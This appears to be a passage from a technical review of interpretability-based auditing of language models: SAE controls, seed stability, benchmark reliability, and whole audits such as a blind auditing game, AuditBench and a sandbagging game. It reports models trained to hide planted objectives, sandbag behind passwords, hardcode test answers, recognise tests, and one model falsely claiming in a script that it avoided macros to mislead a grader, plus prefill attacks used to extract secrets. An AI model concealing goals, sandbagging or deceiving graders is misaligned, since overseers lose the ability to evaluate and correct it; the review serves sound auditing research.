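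A more drastic control replaces the target model with an untrained one. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 features from each SAE and score the labels by fuzzing. The scores were similar for trained and random models in many settings, especially with the larger models.

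A likely reason is that every occurrence of a token enters the model as the same vector, and a random network transforms it in much the same way each time. An SAE can then learn a feature for "Tokyo" even though the network has learned nothing about cities, and the label "the word Tokyo" easily scores well. Consistent with this, scores fell almost to chance when the researchers gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector.

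The features did differ in a way that the scores missed. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity is spread over different tokens. With π(v) for the share of the activity that falls on token v, the entropy is

H = −Σ_v π(v) log π(v)

A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to 20 tokens has an entropy of 3.0. The entropy rose with depth in trained models, as features became less tied to single words, and stayed lower in random models. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average label score is poor evidence that an SAE has learned something from a trained model, not that SAEs learn nothing from one. For an audit, the result casts more doubt on features that respond to a few words than on a feature that responds to lies in many different wordings.

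At least one method passes this control, which compares trained models with random ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) tested both kinds of model with a method that reads features from an activation's raw entries. Qwen 3.5 4B scored 0.80 with its trained weights and 0.61 with random ones. None of the 175 features tested reached the paper's threshold of 0.75 in the random versions of Qwen or Gemma 3 4B, but 11 did in the random version of Mistral 7B.

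Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and randomised part of the SAE instead. In their mildest version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, this version's labels scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a normal SAE. It also worked about as well as the normal SAE for changing a single fact, such as which country Paris is in, without disturbing others.

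This control still leaves training plenty of room to make each direction meaningful. A direction of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of 0.6 in a perpendicular direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Stricter versions, which completely fix the decoder or the encoder, did worse. They reduced the explained variance of another SAE type from 0.85 to about 0.6, and with a fixed encoder, only about 30% of features had a label score above 0.7. Still, the strict versions did well enough on some tests to show that a large dictionary contains useful features partly by chance.

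The same researchers tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. All four SAE types explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered 7% to 9% of the directions and the fourth recovered 43%. The SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most common directions, which fits the earlier arithmetic on why a rare trigger gets no feature.

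### Retraining with another seed

An SAE's starting weights depend on a random seed. If a feature appears with some seeds but not others, it may be one of many equally good ways to divide up the activations, and not something the target model represents separately.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

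By this rule, two SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, each with about 32,000 features, shared 42% of them, and two trained on Llama 3 8B, each with 131,000 features, shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of one SAE's features had no partner in the other eight. Agreement fell with larger dictionaries and more active features per token, and rose with longer training. It was also higher for SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs.

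A feature with no match in another SAE can still have a good label. One such feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.87. The lack of a match is therefore weak evidence that a feature is meaningless, and a single SAE probably misses many interpretable features.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and compared only their decoder directions. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The stable features accounted for most of the reconstruction. The unstable ones were active less than half as often, and their labels more often described spelling or punctuation. More training reduced the share of unstable features only up to a point, and about 8% were still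 unstable after 10 billion tokens.

Many unstable features came from regions of activation space that every SAE covered but divided differently. Suppose one SAE learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. Both sets consist of perpendicular directions and span the same three-dimensional space. But the highest cosine similarity between directions from the two sets is 0.67, so no features match at a threshold of 0.7. An auditor whose feature fails to reappear should check whether a few features of the new SAE can be combined to reproduce its direction. The number of features must be small because thousands of them can be combined to reproduce any direction.

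Stability across seeds is also a useful check when label scores are misleading. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the labels could still score well, but hardly any features were stable across seeds.

An auditor doesn't need 96 SAEs to test whether a feature is stable, because a feature that reappears in half of all retrainings has only a 1 in 16 chance of reappearing in four out of four. Each retraining must use a different seed, though. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that all the Gemma Scope SAEs started from the same seed, which may partly explain any agreement between them.

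A feature that reappears across seeds can still be wrong, because training can produce the same mistake with every seed. Retraining would probably reproduce the combined "recipe" and "child" direction from the earlier example. If a feature doesn't reappear, that also doesn't invalidate a score that uses the whole dictionary. Suresh and colleagues repeated their experiments on unusual inputs with SAEs from three other seeds and got nearly identical results.

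### Benchmarks for whole dictionaries

Auditors rarely have time to run every check on every feature, so they may choose a dictionary by its benchmark scores. SAEBench is the standard collection of such tests. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of them, including automatic labelling and three kinds that need some explanation:

- **Sparse probing** trains a classifier for a known concept on a handful of SAE features. One version, sae-probes, uses the 113 yes-or-no tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues.
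- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts from a classifier that has confused two properties, such as profession and gender. It removes the SAE features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** trains a classifier for each of several professions. It removes the features that matter most for one profession and measures how much more that classifier suffers than the others.

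Chanin ran each benchmark five times on the same SAE with different seeds, so any variation was noise. A difference between two SAEs, each tested once, has to exceed about 3.93 times the standard deviation of those five runs to be reliable at the 95% level.

| Benchmark | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
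| Automatic labelling | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 features removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 features removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations with 16,384 known features, and checked whether the benchmarks gave higher scores to the SAEs whose directions best matched the true ones. Sparse probing did, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 on features that the SAEs could be expected to learn. TPP's correlation was about zero at its usual setting. SCR's was 0.65 with the usual 10 features removed, but −0.64 with 500 removed. Even with 10 removed, SCR ranked an SAE built from the true features below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

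On Gemma 2 2B, both SCR and TPP scores also fell during training when the tests removed 500 features, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. Chanin concludes that researchers should not use either benchmark to evaluate SAEs. The most reliable benchmark was sae-probes, though it did not reliably distinguish variants of the same design.

A good score on sae-probes does not show that a feature's decoder direction is correct. Chanin shuffled an SAE's decoder, so that each feature kept its activations but received another feature's direction. The sae-probes score stayed at 0.881 and the labelling score at 0.790, because both benchmarks test only when a feature is active. If an auditor confirms a feature's label this way and then steers with its decoder direction, neither benchmark has tested that direction.

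### Predicting a behaviour without causing it

A feature can pass every check so far and still have no effect on what the model does. Suppose features *a* and *b* are both 1 on true statements and 0 on false ones, but later layers use only *a*. A linear probe for truth might give each a weight of one half, so its weights wouldn't show which feature the model uses. Removing either feature halves the probe's output on true statements, but only removing *a* changes the model's answer.

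Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, looked for this difference in Gemma 2 9B. They told the model to answer deceptively when judging whether statements were true, and used a linear probe that separates true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98. They then ranked the 16,384 features of an SAE in two ways. The first ranking used each feature's alignment with the probe, |w · dᵢ|, where w is the probe's direction and dᵢ is the feature's decoder direction. The second used the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False" with respect to the feature's strength. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings.

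To test the features directly, the researchers removed them from the activation in sets of 16, subtracting each feature's contribution, zᵢdᵢ. They measured how often the model's answer flipped and how far the probe's output moved.

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by both alignment with the probe and activity | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
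| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the features most aligned with the probe moved the probe's output three times as much as removing the features high in both rankings, but flipped half as many answers. A smaller change to the activation doesn't explain this, because removing the aligned features took away more of its length (13.9% against 5.7%). The gap arises partly because alignment ignores whether a feature is ever active. Removing features chosen for both alignment and activity flipped almost as many answers as removing the probe's whole direction, which flipped 18.1%. A probe can therefore help to find the features that affect the model's answers, but its weights alone are a poor guide to them.

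The experiment is better evidence about what makes the model answer "True" or "False" than about deception. Of 800 statements, the model called 710 true before any intervention, so it wasn't simply inverting its answers as instructed. Removing the features high in both rankings changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features evidently make the model more likely to say "True", but removing them doesn't make it honest. The study also covers only one model and one layer.

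Removing a feature tests whether the behaviour depends on it, and adding the feature tests whether it is enough to produce the behaviour. The toxic persona feature passed both tests. A negative result from removal is harder to interpret, because other features may carry the same information and make up for the missing one.

### Steering outside the normal range

When an auditor steers with a feature at a large strength α, the activation may be unlike any the model produces without steering, so the model's behaviour may provide little evidence of what the feature normally does.

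One cause is the rescaling that transformers apply before each attention or MLP part. Suppose an activation has length 100 and the auditor adds a vector of length 300 at right angles to it. The sum has length about 316, and rescaling it to the usual length shrinks the original content to 32% of its former size. The model therefore loses much of its information about the prompt. If it stops refusing a harmful request, the feature may represent compliance, or the model may no longer detect that the request is harmful. A large addition can also activate combinations of neurons that never occur on real text.

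Steering can mislead at moderate strengths too. Adding a feature for the topic of lying may make the model write about lies, and a careless grader could mistake this for lying.

In the running example, the trigger's vector accounts for 5% of the variance, so it is about 22% as long as an activation's typical distance from the mean. Adding it once reproduces the triggered state. Adding ten times as much moves the activation by 2.2 times that typical distance, and the resulting behaviour may not resemble the planted behaviour.

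The auditor should measure how strong the feature gets on real text and start steering within that range. A real effect should appear there and grow gradually as the steering strength α increases. Another feature's direction of the same length is a stricter control than a random direction. The model should still be able to do ordinary tasks while steered. Denoising the steered activations, as Luo and colleagues did, may remove part of a rare state that the denoising model never learned.

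When Tiwari and colleagues removed the features high in both rankings, the model still always answered "True" or "False", and its next-token probabilities changed only slightly, with a KL divergence of 0.11. The first result is weak evidence that the model still worked normally, since a badly disrupted model might also produce a one-word answer.

Activation patching avoids arbitrary strengths by using activations from real text. In an example from Li and colleagues, the model reads "Paris is the capital of", and the researcher replaces the activation at one token with the corresponding one from "Rome is the capital of". The new activation is normal in itself, but it may not fit the rest of the sentence. Patching replaces the whole activation at that position, so a changed answer shows that the position matters but not which feature is responsible. To test one feature, the auditor can set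 only that feature's strength to its value in the Rome sentence.

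## Results of whole audits

In a whole audit, someone receives a model, knows at most that something may be wrong with it, and has to report what the problem is. Researchers have run several such audits on models with planted faults. A fair evaluation compares each result with that of the best simpler tool, such as chatting with the model or searching its training data.

### The blind auditing game

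Marks and colleagues organised a blind audit of the reward-model organism. One group trained the model and kept the details secret from four auditing teams. A report passed if it attributed the poem habit to known reward-model biases and listed more than 90% of those biases.

| Team | Access | Route to the objective | Hours worked | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, SAEs | An SAE feature for reward-model bias | 1.5 | 1.5 |
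| 2 | Weights, training data, SAEs | Odd behaviours, then an SAE feature | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights, training data, no SAEs | Forced openings, then a keyword search | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Chat only | Never found it | 14+ | 70+ |

Team 1 was a single researcher, who ran the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" through the model and read the SAE features active at the full stop. After almost 200 other features, the researcher found one for reward-model bias, which led to the synthetic documents. The search took 90 minutes, but this overstates the speed of auditing with SAEs because it is the fastest result from a larger group. The organisers had planned only one team with SAEs, and split it in two after this researcher, who was in New York, finished before most of the others in California were awake. The other members needed 31 researcher-hours with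 the same tools.

Team 2 started by chatting with the model and listing its odd habits. They found a feature that was active when the model abruptly changed the subject, for example to recommend a film, and then examined features with similar decoder directions. One of these led them to 44 training examples, out of about 70,000, in which private notes about the biases had been left in by mistake. Finally, they put the habits into one prompt and found that the eighth most active feature on it was for reward-model bias.

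Team 3 used prefilling: they wrote the start of the model's answer and let the model continue. Their opening imitated a private note reminding the model what not to mention. Some of the hundreds of continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. Searching the training data for such terms would have found the documents, but the team had found them slightly earlier by searching for a fictional person's name that happened to recur. The model's concealment training had included similar attacks, yet 11% of its continuations of one such opening still mentioned reward models or the training method that uses them.

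Team 4, a group of researchers from outside Anthropic, identified less than 15% of the biased behaviours. They noticed that the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10 on average, but couldn't rule out that its developers had trained each habit directly. They could have ruled out many such explanations by looking at the training data. The model would also have described the Oxford study in detail if asked about it by name.

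### Did the SAE add anything to a text search?

After the game, Marks and colleagues tested whether semantic search, in which a small language model finds the documents closest in meaning to a query, could replace team 1's SAE. When they used team 1's sentence as the query, one of the synthetic documents ranked 20th out of 4.5 million documents. This supports the earlier worry that an SAE may only help an auditor search for incriminating text.

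The SAE did better when the organism showed its habits without discussing them. A feature for reward-model bias ranked 18th of 1 million by total activity when the organism added gold's atomic number to an answer about wedding rings, and 51st when it added an extra verse to a one-line poem. Semantic search usually failed on such examples. Two features for reward-model bias were also active at the start of more than 90% of the assistant's turns in 100 ordinary chats, which links the documents to the behaviour.

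But the researchers already knew the answer when they ran these tests, and they used an SAE trained on a corpus that contained the synthetic documents. This SAE was also better than the teams' SAEs, which were trained on a mixture with 3.4% chat and reinforcement-learning data and had less clear features for reward-model bias, for reasons the researchers don't understand.

### The same audit with AI agents

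A human team can audit a model only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit many times with agents run by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it had no knowledge of the original game. All the agents could talk to the organism. Some also had an NLA or an SAE, both trained on generic text, and some could search the organism's training data.

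Anthropic reports that agents without training data found the root cause in 12% to 15% of runs when they had an NLA and in less than 3% when they did not, even if they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the organism to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA over the response, and read that the ingredient was an instance of "known reward model biases". SAEs did not reliably help in any set-up.

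This is the clearest case of a self-supervised method succeeding in a whole audit where simpler tools had mostly failed. The result would be more convincing if the comparison included an agent that could sample hundreds of forced openings, as team 3 did. The NLA also helped agents only with the root cause, not with finding significantly more of the organism's individual habits.

The advantage disappeared when the agents could search the pretraining corpus, because search alone did well and the NLA was almost a distraction. Surprisingly, agents did worse when they could also search the data from later training. They seemed to assume that the fault came from later training, and they spent most of their searches on that data. An NLA raised the success rate in that set-up, but part of its benefit may have been to make up for a poor search strategy.

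The win rates also depend on a change to the grading rubric. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports using a rubric from earlier work, which gave too little credit to evidence from inside the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added a clause that accepts descriptions in which the model labels its own behaviour as reward-model bias. Two authors graded 22 reports by hand, adjusted the rubric until Claude's grades agreed with theirs, and then used that version for all runs.

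The change is reasonable, because the old rubric favoured agents that found documents, and an agent without training data has none to find. SAE evidence could also qualify under the new clause. But the clause rewards the kind of statement that an NLA produces, and NLAs often produce false ones, although the statement in this audit was true. A win rate on one model with a known fault can't show how often an agent would report a hidden objective in a normal model.

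That matters because an auditor would have to run the agent several times. If each run succeeds 13% of the time, independently of the others, ten runs have a 75% chance of at least one success. The auditor would then have ten reports, most of them wrong about the cause, and would need another way to tell which is right.

### AuditBench

Testing an auditing tool on only one model can make the tool look better or worse than it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 56 target models, all built from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. There are four models for each behaviour, which combine two ways of planting it with two ways of hiding it.

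Each model was trained on either 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the planted behaviour, or 40,000 synthetic documents describing it. It was also trained to hide the behaviour, using answers from which another model had removed any confession. For half of the models, this second kind of training used a method called KTO, which also penalises the original confessions and hides the behaviour better.

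A Claude Haiku 4.5 agent audited every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It could always chat with the target. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any of them was right, which is a looser standard than a real audit would use. The table gives overall success rates where the paper states them.

| Added to ordinary chat | What it provides | Success |
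|---|---|---|
| Text completion with a prompt generator | Continuations of many plain texts, without chat formatting | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a prompt generator | Messages that the target writes in the user's place | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a prompt generator | Continuations of many forced openings | 51.6% |
| Nothing | | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without a generator | One sample at a time, from the agent's own prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
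| Petri | Results from another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Answers with an "honesty" direction added to the activations | 22.3% |

The prompt generator is a helper model that writes 20 or 100 scenarios at a time, runs the target on all of them and returns the results. It raised the success rate of every technique it was combined with.

Five of the tools used activations: two kinds of steering, an SAE, activation oracles, and the logit lens, which reads a middle layer's activations as if they were next-token predictions. These five raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and hidden without KTO. They made almost no difference on the corresponding models trained on conversations, and lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on KTO models. Activation oracles and one form of steering did best, while the SAE and the logit lens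 helped little on any type of model.

The prompt generator's lead also depended on how the target was trained. On document-trained models, text completion with a generator succeeded more than 80% of the time. The format resembles those models' training data, which may make that data easy for them to reproduce. On conversation-trained models that were also trained with KTO to hide their behavior, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve did worse.

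The SAE clearly helped in one case, a document-trained model that argued against regulating AI when it discussed specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with plain chat, and in 8 when it had SAE features about AI governance and criticism of governments as clues. But it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two prompt generators. None of the activation tools helped the agent find the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers. User sampling with a generator worked in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two models, because the target wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

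### Why good evidence did not help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also evaluated each tool's output without the agent. They told a language model the hidden behaviour and had it judge whether the output was strong evidence for that behaviour. Tools that did well on such tests often failed to help the agent. The researchers call this mismatch the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three reasons for it.

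One problem is that the agent underused the tools. It never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it prefilled the target's response, it often used words the target would probably have written anyway. The prompt generator solved this by writing varied prompts for the agent.

Misleading output also used up the agent's time. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as the others, and half of them used their questions to follow up Petri's ideas, such as self-preservation. Agents with Petri found a planted concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs, whereas agents without it found the concern in 60. Petri did help agents find another behaviour, agreeing with users who are wrong, which they found in 41 of 64 runs with Petri and 17 without.

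The third reason is that recognising evidence for a known behaviour is easier than guessing the behaviour from the evidence. One target cheated on impossible coding problems by hardcoding the test answers. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, which are recognisably relevant once you know the behaviour, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code.

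The SAE also had some avoidable disadvantages. It was a public SAE for the original Llama, so it had no features for anything that only the finetuned models represent. The agent received features from 50 fixed, general prompts and couldn't apply the SAE to text it chose, so it may have missed behaviours that appear only in particular situations. The tool also ranked features by their strength, whereas OpenAI's researchers found the toxic persona by ranking features by how much they had changed after finetuning. The results are therefore stronger evidence against this tool than against SAEs in general.

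The study also found one fault that nobody had planted. The researchers used a language model to look for unexpected behaviour in 11,060 audit transcripts, without using activations. The scan found that some targets finished their answer and then made up the user's reply. Almost all of these were KTO models. In an average of 11.2% of the KTO training pairs, the text to imitate was mistakenly a user's message. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated every experiment.

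An informal independent test has since applied NLAs to AuditBench's 70B models and to versions without concealment training. A language model read the NLA's descriptions of selected tokens and guessed the behaviour. When the selected tokens were those the NLA reconstructed worst, the guesses were right about 40% of the time for models without concealment training, 31% for models trained to conceal without KTO, and never for KTO models. A more lenient score, based on whether descriptions pointed towards the known behaviour, was still only about 8% for KTO models. The test used five runs per model and had no agent to ask questions or choose where to apply the NLA, so it probably underestimates what an auditor could do with an NLA. But it gives no evidence that NLAs overcome the concealment that defeated the other tools.

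### The sandbagging game

An audit can also wrongly accuse harmless models, a risk that neither the reward-model game nor AuditBench measures. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave auditors five models. Two deliberately underperformed on tests, and three were harmless. Some of the harmless models had distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives.

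Cedar, one of the two sandbagging models, was a version of Llama 3.3 70B that imitated the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B unless the prompt contained a password, so its mistakes looked like those of a weaker model. Oak, the other sandbagging model, underperformed only on hacking exercises, and only when the list of available tools was indented with the usual four spaces.

After 160 hours of work, the auditors had classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three harmless models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". They relied mostly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts. Linear probes for deception correctly gave Cedar high scores, but the probes also responded to double negatives, and the auditors didn't trust them.

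The best tool, which the auditors could use only in a second phase, was finetuning a model on a single correct answer from the test. This exposed Cedar by restoring its full performance. It would also have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points, but the auditors ran out of time to try it on Oak. However, it raised one harmless model's score on a science test by 10 points, and the auditors continued to suspect that model. In the end, two of their five classifications were correct.

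The auditors didn't use SAEs, because training one for each model would have taken too long. Taylor and colleagues applied a public SAE for Llama 3.3 70B to Cedar and Oak after the game, when the answers were known. Some of the most active features concerned programming errors, hedging and refusal, which could be weak evidence that a model is holding back. These features appeared more often in the sandbagging models than in the original Llama.

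One feature, labelled as the assistant acknowledging that its information might be wrong, was more active when Cedar took tests than when it chatted, and this difference was larger than in the original Llama or in Cedar with the password. But the feature wasn't among Cedar's most active, so an auditor might never have looked at it. Its overall activity in Cedar wasn't raised, because it was unusually inactive in ordinary chat. Its strength correlated only weakly with how much Cedar underperformed on each test.

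The original Llama was an even stronger reason for caution. Its most active feature on the tests was one for explaining why it can't fulfil an unethical request, although it refused nothing and the feature wasn't among its top 20 in ordinary chat. An auditer who saw that pattern in an unknown model could easily have accused it of sandbagging. The researchers didn't apply SAEs to the game's three harmless models, which came from other base models, so nobody knows how many of them an SAE would have wrongly incriminated. The researchers still disagree about whether SAEs would have helped.

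### Signs that a model recognises a test

Auditors of new frontier models have used NLAs mainly to investigate specific behaviours, such as the Russian replies, and to look for signs that a model recognises a test. A safety test is less informative if the model behaves well only because it recognises the test. Models sometimes write in the transcript that they suspect a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA on Claude Opus 4.6 to look for suspicions that the model didn't write down.

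For each response, a language model grader checked whether any of the NLA's descriptions of 50 random tokens referred to a test or benchmark. If at least one did, the transcript counted as showing awareness. The main difficulty was distinguishing such descriptions from those that merely mentioned an exam-like format. Two of the researchers labelled 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

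By this measure, the rate of awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never expressed it in writing. The rate was 16% in a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. On conversations with real users of Claude, it was below 1%.

Nobody can observe directly whether a model takes a conversation for a test, so the researchers checked whether the measure moved as expected under three manipulations:

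- **Tests and real use.** Awareness should be higher on evaluations than on real conversations, and it generally was. It was positive in 2 of 50 internal coding transcripts, but both were conversations about designing evaluations.
- **Steering.** The researchers found a direction by comparing a prompt that announced a test with a matched control. Adding this direction raised measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered awareness.
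- **Realistic rewriting.** Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look like ordinary requests. A chemistry exam question, for example, became a message from someone trying to identify a compound they had just made. Awareness stayed the same or fell on all 11, though several of the changes were small enough to be noise.

Each of these checks has a weakness. Steering changes the activations that the NLA reads, so a rise may show only that the NLA can detect the added direction. Rewriting changes the text, so a fall may partly reflect descriptions of an exam format that the grader mistook for awareness. The measure moved in the expected direction under all three checks, which is better evidence than any one of them alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that linear probes might also work for measuring awareness. Asking the model afterwards would take less computation, but the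 model could then notice clues it had missed earlier, or answer dishonestly.

Even if the measure tracks awareness, a rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model considers a test 20% likely or recognises one test in five, because the rate depends on how many tokens the researchers sample. If every token had the same independent chance of a positive description, a rate of 26% with 50 tokens would become 70% with 200. False positives also add up. If the grader wrongly accepted 1 description in 1,000, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware with 50 tokens, which is the threshold the researchers used for noise. The rate can also be too low, as it was in the blackmail scenario. The measure is therefore useful for comparing evaluations or versions of a prompt, but not for estimating how often a model recognises a test.

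### Use in system cards

Anthropic publishes a system card, a long report on capabilities and safety tests, with each new model. The card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, describes activation oracles, attribution graphs and SAE features as practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour. The card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April, has separate sections on awareness of tests and awareness of graders that the model doesn't express in writing.

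In one case from that audit, Mythos Preview had to complete a task without macros. It used one anyway and added a line to its script claiming that it hadn't. The NLA's descriptions mentioned a grader and described the line as a way to mislead it, although the model had written nothing about misleading a grader. Anyone who read the script could have caught the false claim. The NLA added a possible motive, which is harder to confirm.

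In May, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues said they planned to include NLA checks for unwritten test awareness in future audits before release. In June, Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 reported significant awareness of tests and of grading that the model didn't always put into words, and introduced more detailed measurements of it. The card also reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions for a user, and that "interpretability analyses" indicated it represented them as transgressive at the time. The card's summary doesn't name the method used, so it isn't evidence for NLAs or SAEs specifically. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5, also from June, reports that the model wrote that it suspected a test significantly more often than earlier models did, and auditors can find such remarks by reading the transcript.
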